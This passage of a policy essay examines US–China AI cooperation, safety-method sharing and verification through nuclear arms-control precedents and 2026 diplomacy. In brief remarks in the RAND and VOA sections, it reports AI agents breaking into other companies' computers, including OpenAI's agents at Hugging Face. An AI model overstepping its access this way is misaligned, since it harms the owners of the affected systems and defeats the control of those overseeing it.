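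This impressive record does not show how much the treaty achieved, because countries that did not want a bomb had the least reason not to sign. Kennedy's warning is also a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty, because he was describing a possibility he wanted to prevent.

### Did civilian help restrain states or equip them?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues that civilian nuclear aid spread nuclear weapons. The study covers more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of aid that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors. Fuhrmann's later book adds that the risk is greatest when an international crisis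 follows the aid, as it did in India.

The main difficulty with this evidence is that a country that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help first, so some of the link may exist because ambition led to assistance. The agreements also begin 18 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so many of them lacked its promises and inspections. They are better evidence about sharing nuclear technology in general than about sharing it in exchange for restraint.

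Civilian nuclear help can also multiply the risk that a country starts a weapons programme and still leave that risk small. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 0.5% chance each year of starting one, and that help triples it. The chance that it starts one within ten years rises from about 5% to 14%, which is a serious increase, but it will still probably not start one. This may be why Fuhrmann's finding is compatible with thousands of agreements and only nine nuclear-armed states.

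Stafford and Trager acknowledge the controversy but call the treaty remarkably successful. They think civilian help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine not to develop or keep nuclear weapons. They could be right even if Fuhrmann is right that such help made bombs more likely on average. A reactor makes it easier to build a bomb, but a country that depends on foreign fuel and parts also has something to lose if its suppliers withdraw.

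Suppliers often did not use help as a reward for restraint. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann used the same set of agreements to examine who received help, and found very little support for the idea that non-proliferation guided suppliers. The results fitted better with political motives, such as strengthening ties with other democracies.

Alliances probably restrained the most capable countries more than offers of reactor technology did. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs and had dangerous neighbours, but they were under American protection and could afford civilian nuclear power on their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that smaller states accept limits because a great power can offer them more security than their own weapons would. They add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked because the major powers made it central to their foreign policy, protecting states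 that complied and threatening those that did not. Such promises can fail, as they did for Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s after receiving security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia invaded it in 2014.

### What have great powers given up?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricts smaller states, and great powers have been much less willing to restrict themselves. Ted Greenwood, quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, found in 1986 that no agreement had stopped an advance that the United States wanted when it signed and could achieve while the agreement lasted. He acknowledged that agreements might have held back the Soviet Union in one area. The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited how many separately aimed warheads (MIRVs) each side could put on its existing missiles.

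Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They listed arms-control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology when no other weapon could do the same job. A review of weapons bans that CNAS (2022) summarises also found that states resist giving up a weapon that is their only means of achieving a particular goal.

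The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an apparent exception. The major powers promised not to develop or stockpile an entire class of weapons, but they already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful and less likely to harm their own side. British analysts thought that biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb. The convention had no provisions for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.

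The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned deploying nuclear weapons in space, but not developing them. Scoville (1977), in *Meaningful Arms Control*, wrote that neither superpower really wanted the weapons it was giving up. He did credit the treaty with one practical effect, which was to end many of the design studies for the fanciful space weapons that aerospace companies had been proposing.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles, which both superpowers had spent years working on. The Soviet Union had paraded a large interceptor through Moscow in 1964. The treaty limited each side to a small number of interceptors and banned the development and deployment of some types, such as those based in space.

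However, the defences did not work well enough to be of much use. The National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* says the United States kept its Nike-X system in development because the system could not cope with the attacks planners expected. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009) says the treaty "codified a fact of life", since each country was vulnerable to the other with or without it. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty because it wanted stronger defences against newer nuclear powers such as North Korea, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *How the U.S. Tried to Contain the Arms Race* (2025).

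A companion agreement in 1972 froze the number of long-range missiles but did not restrict MIRVs, which worked and which the United States was already deploying. This closely fits Greenwood's judgement. It also shows the drawback of refusing to limit a temporary advantage, because within a few years the Soviet Union was putting MIRVs on its own missiles, which were larger and could carry more warheads.

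The best counter-example is probably the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed working missiles. The Soviet Union had to destroy more, according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*. But the treaty covered only missiles launched from land, within a certain range, and both countries kept missiles on submarines and aircraft that could hit many of the same targets. Greenwood considered the treaty more significant than earlier ones, but noted that it banned one use of a known technology and did not stop technical development. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

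Greenwood's rule and the one in Emery-Xu and colleagues are both hard to disprove, because when a state gives up a weapon by treaty, a sceptic can always say that the state did not really want it or had a substitute. President Reagan began a large missile-defence programme in 1983, and the 1972 treaty, which stayed in force for another 19 years, may have restrained it. This does not count against Greenwood's rule, because the United States had not wanted such a programme in 1972 and could not have made it work. Scoville's example of the abandoned design studies suggests that an early ban can also stop engineers and officials from developing an idea to the point where the state wants it, an effect that both rules miss.

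### What carries over to AI

Negotiations over AI would face almost the same dispute over the order of steps. The United States would want to know what chips and research programmes China had before slowing its own laboratories, and China would fear revealing them to a rival that could then abandon the agreement. Sharing algorithms would make the problem worse for the leading state. In 1946 the United States planned to keep its most valuable possessions until the last step, but a state that publishes its best training methods can no longer withhold them if its rival breaks the agreement.

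Nuclear agreements also had the advantage of covering scarce materials, which inspectors can weigh and nobody can copy. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but the attempt to corner the uranium supply shows the danger of relying on them too heavily. In December 1945 Groves claimed that an American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's uranium output. He thought the Soviet Union would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use its own low-grade ore, but the Soviets had a bomb less than four years later. Controlling a scarce input can still delay a rival, but a leader that overestimates the delay may miss the chance to make a deal while it still has something to offer.

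Civilian and military uses are also easier to tell apart in nuclear technology than in AI. Fuel for most power stations contains less than 5% uranium-235, and a bomb usually needs about 90%, so inspectors can measure how close a country's uranium is to weapons grade. They have no comparable measurement for general-purpose AI. Still, the nuclear division was less clear than planners hoped in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report relied partly on "denaturing", which meant mixing other forms of uranium or plutonium into reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists doubted this from the start, and it never became a dependable safeguard.

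Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest copying another part of the nuclear arrangement, giving countries the benefits of a technology without the means of producing it. Offering access to AI models through an online service would do this, much as a supplier can sell reactor fuel without building the buyer an enrichment plant. Fuhrmann's findings suggest that even such limited help may do some harm.

Such a bargain would be easier to apply to countries that are far behind than to China. The United States could offer smaller states protection as well as technology, as it did in the nuclear case, but it cannot plausibly offer to protect China from the United States. Its position towards China looks more like its position towards the Soviet Union in 1946. The United States and China could still make a non-proliferation agreement to keep dangerous systems away from others, as Washington and Moscow cooperated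 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Chinese companies would then have to stop releasing their most powerful models openly.

Once each nuclear superpower could absorb a first strike and still destroy the other, extra warheads mattered much less, which helped make the START reductions possible. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being valuable. General-purpose AI also has no real substitute, so history gives little reason to expect a lasting ban on developing it. Limits on narrow military uses are more promising, because a state that gives up one use can often do the same job another way.

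Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments owned the early nuclear programmes, and this difference favours agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that companies cannot ignore the law as easily as states can break treaties, and that even countries far behind in AI can impose large fines on them. This advantage may shrink if governments take over AI development as its military value grows.

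## Can rivals share only the methods that make AI safer?

A leading state could share only the methods that prevent accidents and unauthorised use, and withhold those that make AI more powerful. It might ask for nothing in return, because an accident in a rival's laboratory could harm the leading state's own people. The United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union for the same reason.

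Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) examines four cases in which the United States considered helping another nuclear power keep its weapons safe: the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia and China in the 1990s, and Pakistan in the 2000s. An accident in any of these countries would have threatened others, yet the United States was more willing to help the Soviet Union and Russia than China or Pakistan. Ding argues that much depended on how complex the technology was. A state can share a simple method by describing it, but a complex one depends on practical skill, so scientists from both countries have to work closely together, which requires trust and risks exposing secrets.

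### Locks for nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link* is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm without the right code, which the national leadership must release to the crew. A thief or a disobedient officer therefore cannot set the weapon off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe.

Early versions of the lock used a four-digit code. There are 10,000 such codes, so an intruder who could try one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Later versions had longer codes and disabled the weapon after a few wrong guesses. Designers also put the lock deep inside the warhead, so that nobody could bypass it without taking the weapon apart.

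These improvements made the locks harder to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that the early locks were simple enough to explain to the Soviet Union without revealing sensitive information about weapons. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962. When China asked about the locks in the 1990s, American officials refused because they thought an explanation would reveal too much about warhead design. Pakistan worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons.

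According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), previous contact between experts also helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on the locks, and the lack of it hindered sharing with China and Pakistan even though other circumstances were favourable. A government that waits for an emergency before introducing its scientists to a rival's may find it is too late to share anything complicated.

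### Laboratory exchanges in the 1990s

From 1994 to 2005, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on warhead safety and security. A similar American exchange with China ran from 1994 to 1999. The scientists improved the storage and monitoring of nuclear material and designed ways to verify disarmament. To protect secrets, they agreed on security rules in advance and discussed procedures and general techniques instead of particular weapon designs.

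Contacts with China had taken a long time to build. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces them to the 1970s. In 1978 and 1979, the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, which Hecker once directed, showed several visiting Chinese delegations its basic research and energy projects.

At a banquet in January 1979, Harold Agnew, an earlier director of Los Alamos, dined with a physicist he knew as K.C. Wang, unaware that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb. The meeting led to an invitation to China, and Agnew later became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese nuclear test site. His hosts let him take home pieces of rock, which American scientists wanted because the type of ground affects the seismic signal from an explosion. Each country was learning about the other's weapons programme through contacts that had begun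 with basic physics.

The exchange with China ended in 1999, when a congressional inquiry known as the Cox Report accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Hecker rejects the common American belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft. He says cooperation helped China develop a modern nuclear regulator and guard its nuclear material better. As a former laboratory director, he is not a neutral witness. But cooperation could have made Chinese material safer even if some secrets leaked. The exchange lost its political support before anyone had established how much harm it had done.

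In 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. NTI held unofficial talks between experts at the centre in July 2026.

### Which AI safety methods give away little?

Ding's distinction suggests that states could share a checklist for reporting AI accidents more easily than a training method that takes months of joint work to learn. But sharing even a very simple method can help a rival build more capable AI. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which evaluators have used to find out how much a model can do. It greatly improved performance on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some reasoning models. The early nuclear locks were easy to share because they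 were simple and did not make a bomb more powerful. Many AI safety methods are complex, make AI more capable, or both.

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperating on safety. It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They conclude that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and shared procedures than on research infrastructure or model testing. The table applies their reasoning, and RAND's, to different kinds of safety work, starting with those that give away the least.

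| Safety work | What a rival could gain | How much AI capability it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Knowledge of a failure, and perhaps of a weakness it could exploit | Very little |
| Written risk procedures | Little, if they record what both sides already know | Very little |
| Security standards for model weights | Better protection for its own models | Little, if each side keeps its actual defences secret |
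| Tests for dangerous abilities | Ways to get more out of a model, and a target to train towards | Moderate to high |
| Training methods for reliability | Models that are more useful as well as safer | High, unless the rival already has them |

RAND considers incident reporting and risk procedures safer topics than technical work. For example, a company could report that an AI agent had broken into another company's computers without revealing how it had trained the agent. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of it. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident and who should hear about it.

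Security standards would help stop criminals or terrorists from stealing powerful models, but they are of little use to a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. A nuclear lock works because the weapon stays with its owner and the lock is very hard to bypass, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share safely because, as RAND notes, a developer could use a test of a model's skill at cyberattacks to train that skill. For example, if the British and American institutes that ran the July tests on browser flaws gave them to Moonshot AI, the tests might help its next model do better than Kimi K3. The institutes could instead share general testing software without the sensitive questions, or run the tests in a secure environment that keeps the questions private. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest working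 on less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers, but this would do less to prevent a catastrophe.

Sharing training methods for reliability can help a rival more than sharing other safety methods. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that get higher ratings. This can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful, and developers can use it to instill Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. The basic technique is already public, so a country would give something up only by sharing unpublished improvements.

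Sharing interpretability research, which examines how a model works internally, poses a less direct risk. This research has occasionally inspired more efficient model designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese laboratories with few chips.

One objection to secrecy is that skilled Chinese researchers will soon discover most of these methods themselves. RAND accepts that secrecy may only delay them, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. METR has since measured such an acceleration at Anthropic, which strengthens RAND's argument.

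When rivals develop verification tools together, one side could secretly build in a way to cheat. Pakistan had a similar worry about American locks for its nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

### Could safer technology increase the danger?

A state that receives better safety methods may respond by taking more risks. RAND compares the methods to seatbelts and brakes, which could let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials similarly feared that if Pakistan had reliable locks on its nuclear weapons, it would keep them closer to readiness and the overall danger would rise.

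Stafford and colleagues analyse this effect, which they call *risk compensation*, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait or use what it has, and can choose a safer version or a more capable one. The more capable version improves its chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

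A simplified example with invented numbers shows how safety research can backfire. Suppose a cautious version of a technology has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a faster version has a 20% chance. A moderately hostile state will accept up to 10 percentage points of extra risk to use the faster version, and a very hostile state will accept up to 25. Research then makes the faster version safer.

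| Risk of the faster version | Moderately hostile state | Very hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Uses the cautious version: 2% risk | Uses the faster version: 20% risk |
| 10% | Uses the faster version: 10% risk | Uses the faster version: 10% risk |
| 5% | Uses the faster version: 5% risk | Uses the faster version: 5% risk |

When research halves the danger of the faster version, the moderately hostile state switches to it, and the actual risk rises from 2% to 10%. Further research reduces the risk, but it returns to 2% only when the faster version is as safe as the cautious one. The very hostile state was already using the faster version, so every improvement lowers its risk.

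Stafford and colleagues reach similar conclusions in their full model. Safety improvements can increase the total risk when states are still avoiding the riskiest versions of a technology. Once the technology is safe enough, any further improvement reduces the total risk, and this point comes sooner when the states are more hostile. Sharing safety methods can therefore do more good between bitter enemies than between moderate rivals, though bitter enemies are less likely to agree to it.

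For the United States and China, the objection is strongest where unreliability keeps them from using AI. If a military keeps AI out of some decisions because AI makes too many mistakes, a more reliable system could persuade commanders to use it there. The objection is weaker for commercial models, which companies in both countries already release quickly. It is weaker still for incident reports, because a government that learns of a rival's accident has a reason to be more careful.

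In the model, helping a rival catch up can also reduce the shared risk, because a follower that is both very hostile and fairly capable may take dangerous shortcuts because it is behind. Stafford and colleagues compare such a follower to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support. Participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to what their opponents had just done. The participants were individuals, so the result is only weak evidence about governments. Even if governments behave the same way, a leader that cares mainly about winning would still object to helping the follower.

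### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI accidents but have done much less to share methods of preventing them. At their Washington summit in late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House calls these talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), to speed up work on military crisis communications.

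The White House included the dialogue and the channel in a fact sheet and promised another exchange by November. In its account of the summit, the Chinese government mentioned continuing the dialogue and preventing the misuse of AI, and affirmed that AI must remain under human control. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

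Experts told VOA what might prompt one government to warn the other about an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at the American company Hugging Face in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, since it cannot pass on a warning it has not received.

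On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went a little further and said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. This comes closest to sharing safety methods, but testing is one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider more difficult. The governments could limit the risk by discussing who should test a model and what result should delay its release, while keeping the tests secret.

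Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Bessent's account is the only reported result of the exchange due by November, and there are no reports that the two governments have exchanged testing methods yet.

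The Shenzhen understanding is broader than a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons and appeared in an official American statement. But "involved" could describe an officer who takes a few seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by a machine. In September, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had already called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

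In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between the two countries, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

Lonergan wrote before the Shenzhen meeting. The understanding reached there would limit what armed forces do. Arms control can rest on unwritten restraint, so the understanding could become arms control if both militaries changed how they use AI. However, neither has given the other a way to check for such changes.

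Even as a confidence-building measure, the incident channel may not work when it is most needed. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on a military hotline in February 2023, after a suspected Chinese spy balloon flew over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says Chinese officials avoid talking to the United States until their leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. If an AI system attacked a nuclear command network, the targeted government might have only minutes to decide whether the attack was deliberate.

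## Why do national-security analysts object, and could cheating be detected?

A state loses little if its rival ignores an incident hotline, but it could fall behind if it keeps an agreement to share algorithms or slow development and its rival cheats. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the fullest case against such agreements. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They believe China favours AI arms control because it is behind and plans to cheat. They want the United States to deny AI technology to China and its allies as broadly as possible instead of negotiating.

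### Would China obey the same rules?

Dodge and Hochberg expect a treaty to constrain the United States more than China. American courts would enforce it against American companies, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor compliance during the Cold War.

Some evidence supports this asymmetry. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent stopped. But Morrow concluded that one-sided restraint is rare, and the United States has left treaties it no longer wanted, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Detection is the greater difficulty, because a government can respond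 only to cheating it knows about, and a secret laboratory is harder to notice than a gas attack.

Versailles is a poor example of cheating that nobody could detect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that British and French officials thought the Allied inspections in Germany worked. The British began to worry about what they might miss only as the inspections ended in the 1920s. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the other powers knew Germany was breaking the treaty but lacked the will to punish it.

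Dodge and Hochberg also point out that a state that cheats keeps learning about a weapon after its rival has given it up and stopped. Banning research, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, has this drawback. It would not arise if both states kept working and told each other what they were doing. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors check it. Each would get some warning of the other's progress without having to stop its own work. Daley accepts that the leading state would refuse if it expected even a small lead to give it a lasting monopoly.

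### Would delay help the follower?

The United States leads China by about seven months, so if it stopped work and China continued at its present speed, China would catch up in about seven months. Dodge and Hochberg fear a similar outcome, in which an agreement slows the United States while China tries to speed up.

If both sides really stopped, however, the gap between their models would stay the same, so a pause mainly helps a follower that cheats. The follower could still gain from a pause that both sides observed if its stock of chips kept growing, as in Gan's scenario. But a follower that learns from the leader's new models would slow down once those models stopped appearing, as ChinaTalk argues.

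### Civilian technology and existing leaks

Analysts also object that sharing spreads military capability under a civilian label, as Atoms for Peace did in India. Dodge and Hochberg see the same danger in China's July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would promote technology sharing. They expect the organization to speed the flow of technology to China and its allies while imposing rules that hold back the leading AI country.

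Civilian AI can serve military purposes. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, a commercial tool that thousands of programmers use for ordinary work, to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded.

But China gained that ability without any sharing agreement, and it obtains much other American technology the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude model (Defense One, 2026). Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies have had mixed success in preventing misuse of their models, and that they must balance prevention against keeping their products easy to use.

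NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. A laboratory can reuse such answers without paying for new ones. When American officials complained about the practice in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment.

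Spies can also steal secrets, and staff can leak them. Hendrycks and colleagues think one undiscovered flaw in a common phone or messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They add that a large share of the researchers an American superintelligence project would need are Chinese nationals.

Because of these leaks, an agreement would give away less of the American lead than it seems to, but the lead still has value. According to NDTV, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. It also provides a model's answers without the methods that produced them. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before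 they restrict AI models. If most of the value lies in unpublished methods, sharing them would still be a large concession.

Leaks are also a problem for the policy that Dodge and Hochberg prefer. They report that Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. They conclude that Washington should enforce its controls more strictly. The November 2026 rule on remote access is a step in that direction. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the "half-life" of America's control over key technologies is five to ten years. Denying China the technology could preserve America's lead during that time, but it would give Washington no information about what China was building, and the United States would have less to trade afterwards.

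### Terrorists and other third parties

Shared technology could also reach people both governments want to keep it from. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that advanced AI will help terrorists engineer biological weapons or attack power grids, and they think the attacker has a strong advantage in both cases. They reject the argument that, because AI helps defenders more than attackers, open-weight releases are harmless.

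This is a much better argument against publishing everything than against a private exchange between two governments. But a private exchange would still give thieves a second place to steal the weights from. Secrecy also doesn't keep a capability from third parties forever. Lamberth and Scharre note that open-source equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. A delay that long could still give defenders time to prepare.

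The United States and China both want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so they could cooperate on this even if they shared nothing else. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states track chips, guard the weights of the most advanced models, and encourage AI companies to block malicious requests, as DNA-synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens. But neither government treats releasing model weights openly as unacceptable in itself. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model while continuing to defend open-weight models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

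### Discoveries that states keep secret

Some discoveries are so sensitive that a state would probably withhold them even if it had promised to share them. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about one such discovery. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before telling the public and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

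American officials, supported by eight large technology companies, had already called for a faster move to newer forms of encryption. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the government's problem as how to warn people without causing panic or helping adversaries. The National Security Agency had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). The companies appear to have continued, and they argue in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

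If a treaty requiring states to publish their algorithms covered findings like these, governments and criminals everywhere could learn how to attack systems that defenders had not yet replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027. If the treaty exempted dangerous findings, each state would decide for itself what was dangerous and could use the exemption to hide a great deal.

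Keeping the methods secret is also dangerous. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third laboratory, possibly in China, may find some too. Beijing also now knows that unreleased American models can find such weaknesses, but not how, which gives it more reason to fear what else those models can do.

### How a state could share and still hide its best work

Suppose the United States gave China the weights of Claude Fable 5.2. Chinese researchers could run the model and confirm that it was better than their own and as good as anything American companies were selling. But they could not tell whether an American laboratory had a much stronger model it had not released.

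A shared model shows only that the leader's best model is at least that good. A leader hiding a better model could hand over the same file as an honest one, so receiving it should not reassure the follower much. The dishonest leader might even gain from sharing if the follower cut back its own research in response. The same applies to published training methods. More tests of the shared model would not help, because the follower needs to know what else the leader is doing.

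### Is there anything to inspect?

Dodge and Hochberg think no government could detect cheating. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein, without any change that an inspector could count. They also consider computing time, model weights and engineering talent impossible to inspect or cap.

Lamberth and Scharre are less pessimistic. In their view, whether states want arms control depends on how valuable a weapon is and how horrible they consider it. Whether it is feasible depends on how clear the rules are, whether states can follow them and check that others do, and how many states must agree. A deal between the United States and China has the advantage of needing only two states, at least at first.

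Analysts suggest several ways to check compliance. Inspectors could examine the software, although a state could change it after they left. States could instead limit features that are easy to see, for example by banning all small armed drones because nobody can tell the "smart" ones from the rest. Cold War negotiators similarly limited whole classes of missiles instead of only those with nuclear warheads. States could also agree on how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels, whose crews could watch for violations. Observing behavior would not work for AI in nuclear command systems, which outsiders cannot see.

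The fourth way, controlling computing hardware, is the only one that suits general-purpose models. Lamberth and Scharre think it could work even if some chips escaped control, because training a leading model takes very many chips. Daley agrees that a large training run is fairly visible, since it needs chips, electricity and coordination. The table shows what a rival might learn from different signs of hidden work.

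| Sign | What a rival could learn | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Roughly how many a country has made or bought | What each chip is computing |
| Energy use and buildings | Where large data centres are and roughly how big they are | Whether they are training new models or serving customers |
| Hiring and publications | Which researchers have changed employers or stopped publishing | What those researchers have discovered |
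| Products | A minimum level for the country's best models | Which stronger models its laboratories are keeping in-house |

Algorithmic improvements are the least visible kind of progress and may not show up in training compute at all. Anthropic's recent acceleration, for example, did not show up there. Some models also perform better when they spend longer computing an answer, which requires no new training run.

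Cheating would also have to be detected quickly. Battleships took years to build, which gave spies plenty of time to find them, but training a leading model can take only weeks, and the owner can copy the weights as soon as it finishes. Daley cautions that a system that detects a forbidden run only after that point gives no warning. Monitors would need to see records during training, and the two governments would need to agree in advance on how to respond.

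### The cost of closer inspection

A state would need its rival's cooperation to learn what the rival's chips are computing. But inspections close enough to prove that a state is complying may also expose its weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

In their model, one state might build weapons and another might monitor it. An agreement must give the monitor a good enough chance of detecting cheating without revealing so much that the monitor would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these two requirements can conflict. If a state would gain 30 by cheating successfully and lose 20 if caught, it will comply only if the chance of detection is above 60%, where the expected gain and loss are both 12. If any inspections with more than a 50%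 chance of catching it would also reveal enough to make attacking it worthwhile, no level of inspection can satisfy both sides.

An agreement becomes possible if the monitor's satellites can catch cheating 65% of the time without any inspectors, or if negotiators find a way to catch it 70% of the time without revealing anything important. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

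They test the theory on negotiations from three periods.

| Negotiation | Could rivals check from outside? | What inspections might have revealed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, because the ships were huge and took years to build | Nothing, since neither side needed inspectors | Limits lasted until the mid-1930s |
| Air and land forces, same period | No, because civilian factories and trained men could quickly switch to military work | British shortages and American defences in the Philippines | No agreement |
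| Long-range missiles, SALT I | Yes, because satellites could see the fixed silos | Nothing, since neither side needed inspectors | Agreement in 1972 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, because the launchers could move | Secrets about other missiles, radar and stealth technology | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Much less, after a redesign of the inspections | Treaty in 1987 |
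| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | How Saddam Hussein protected himself | No agreement, and war in 2003 |

The two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles are the most encouraging precedent for AI. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. In the second round it proposed close inspection of a single production plant. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership also decided that its generals were using secrecy more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

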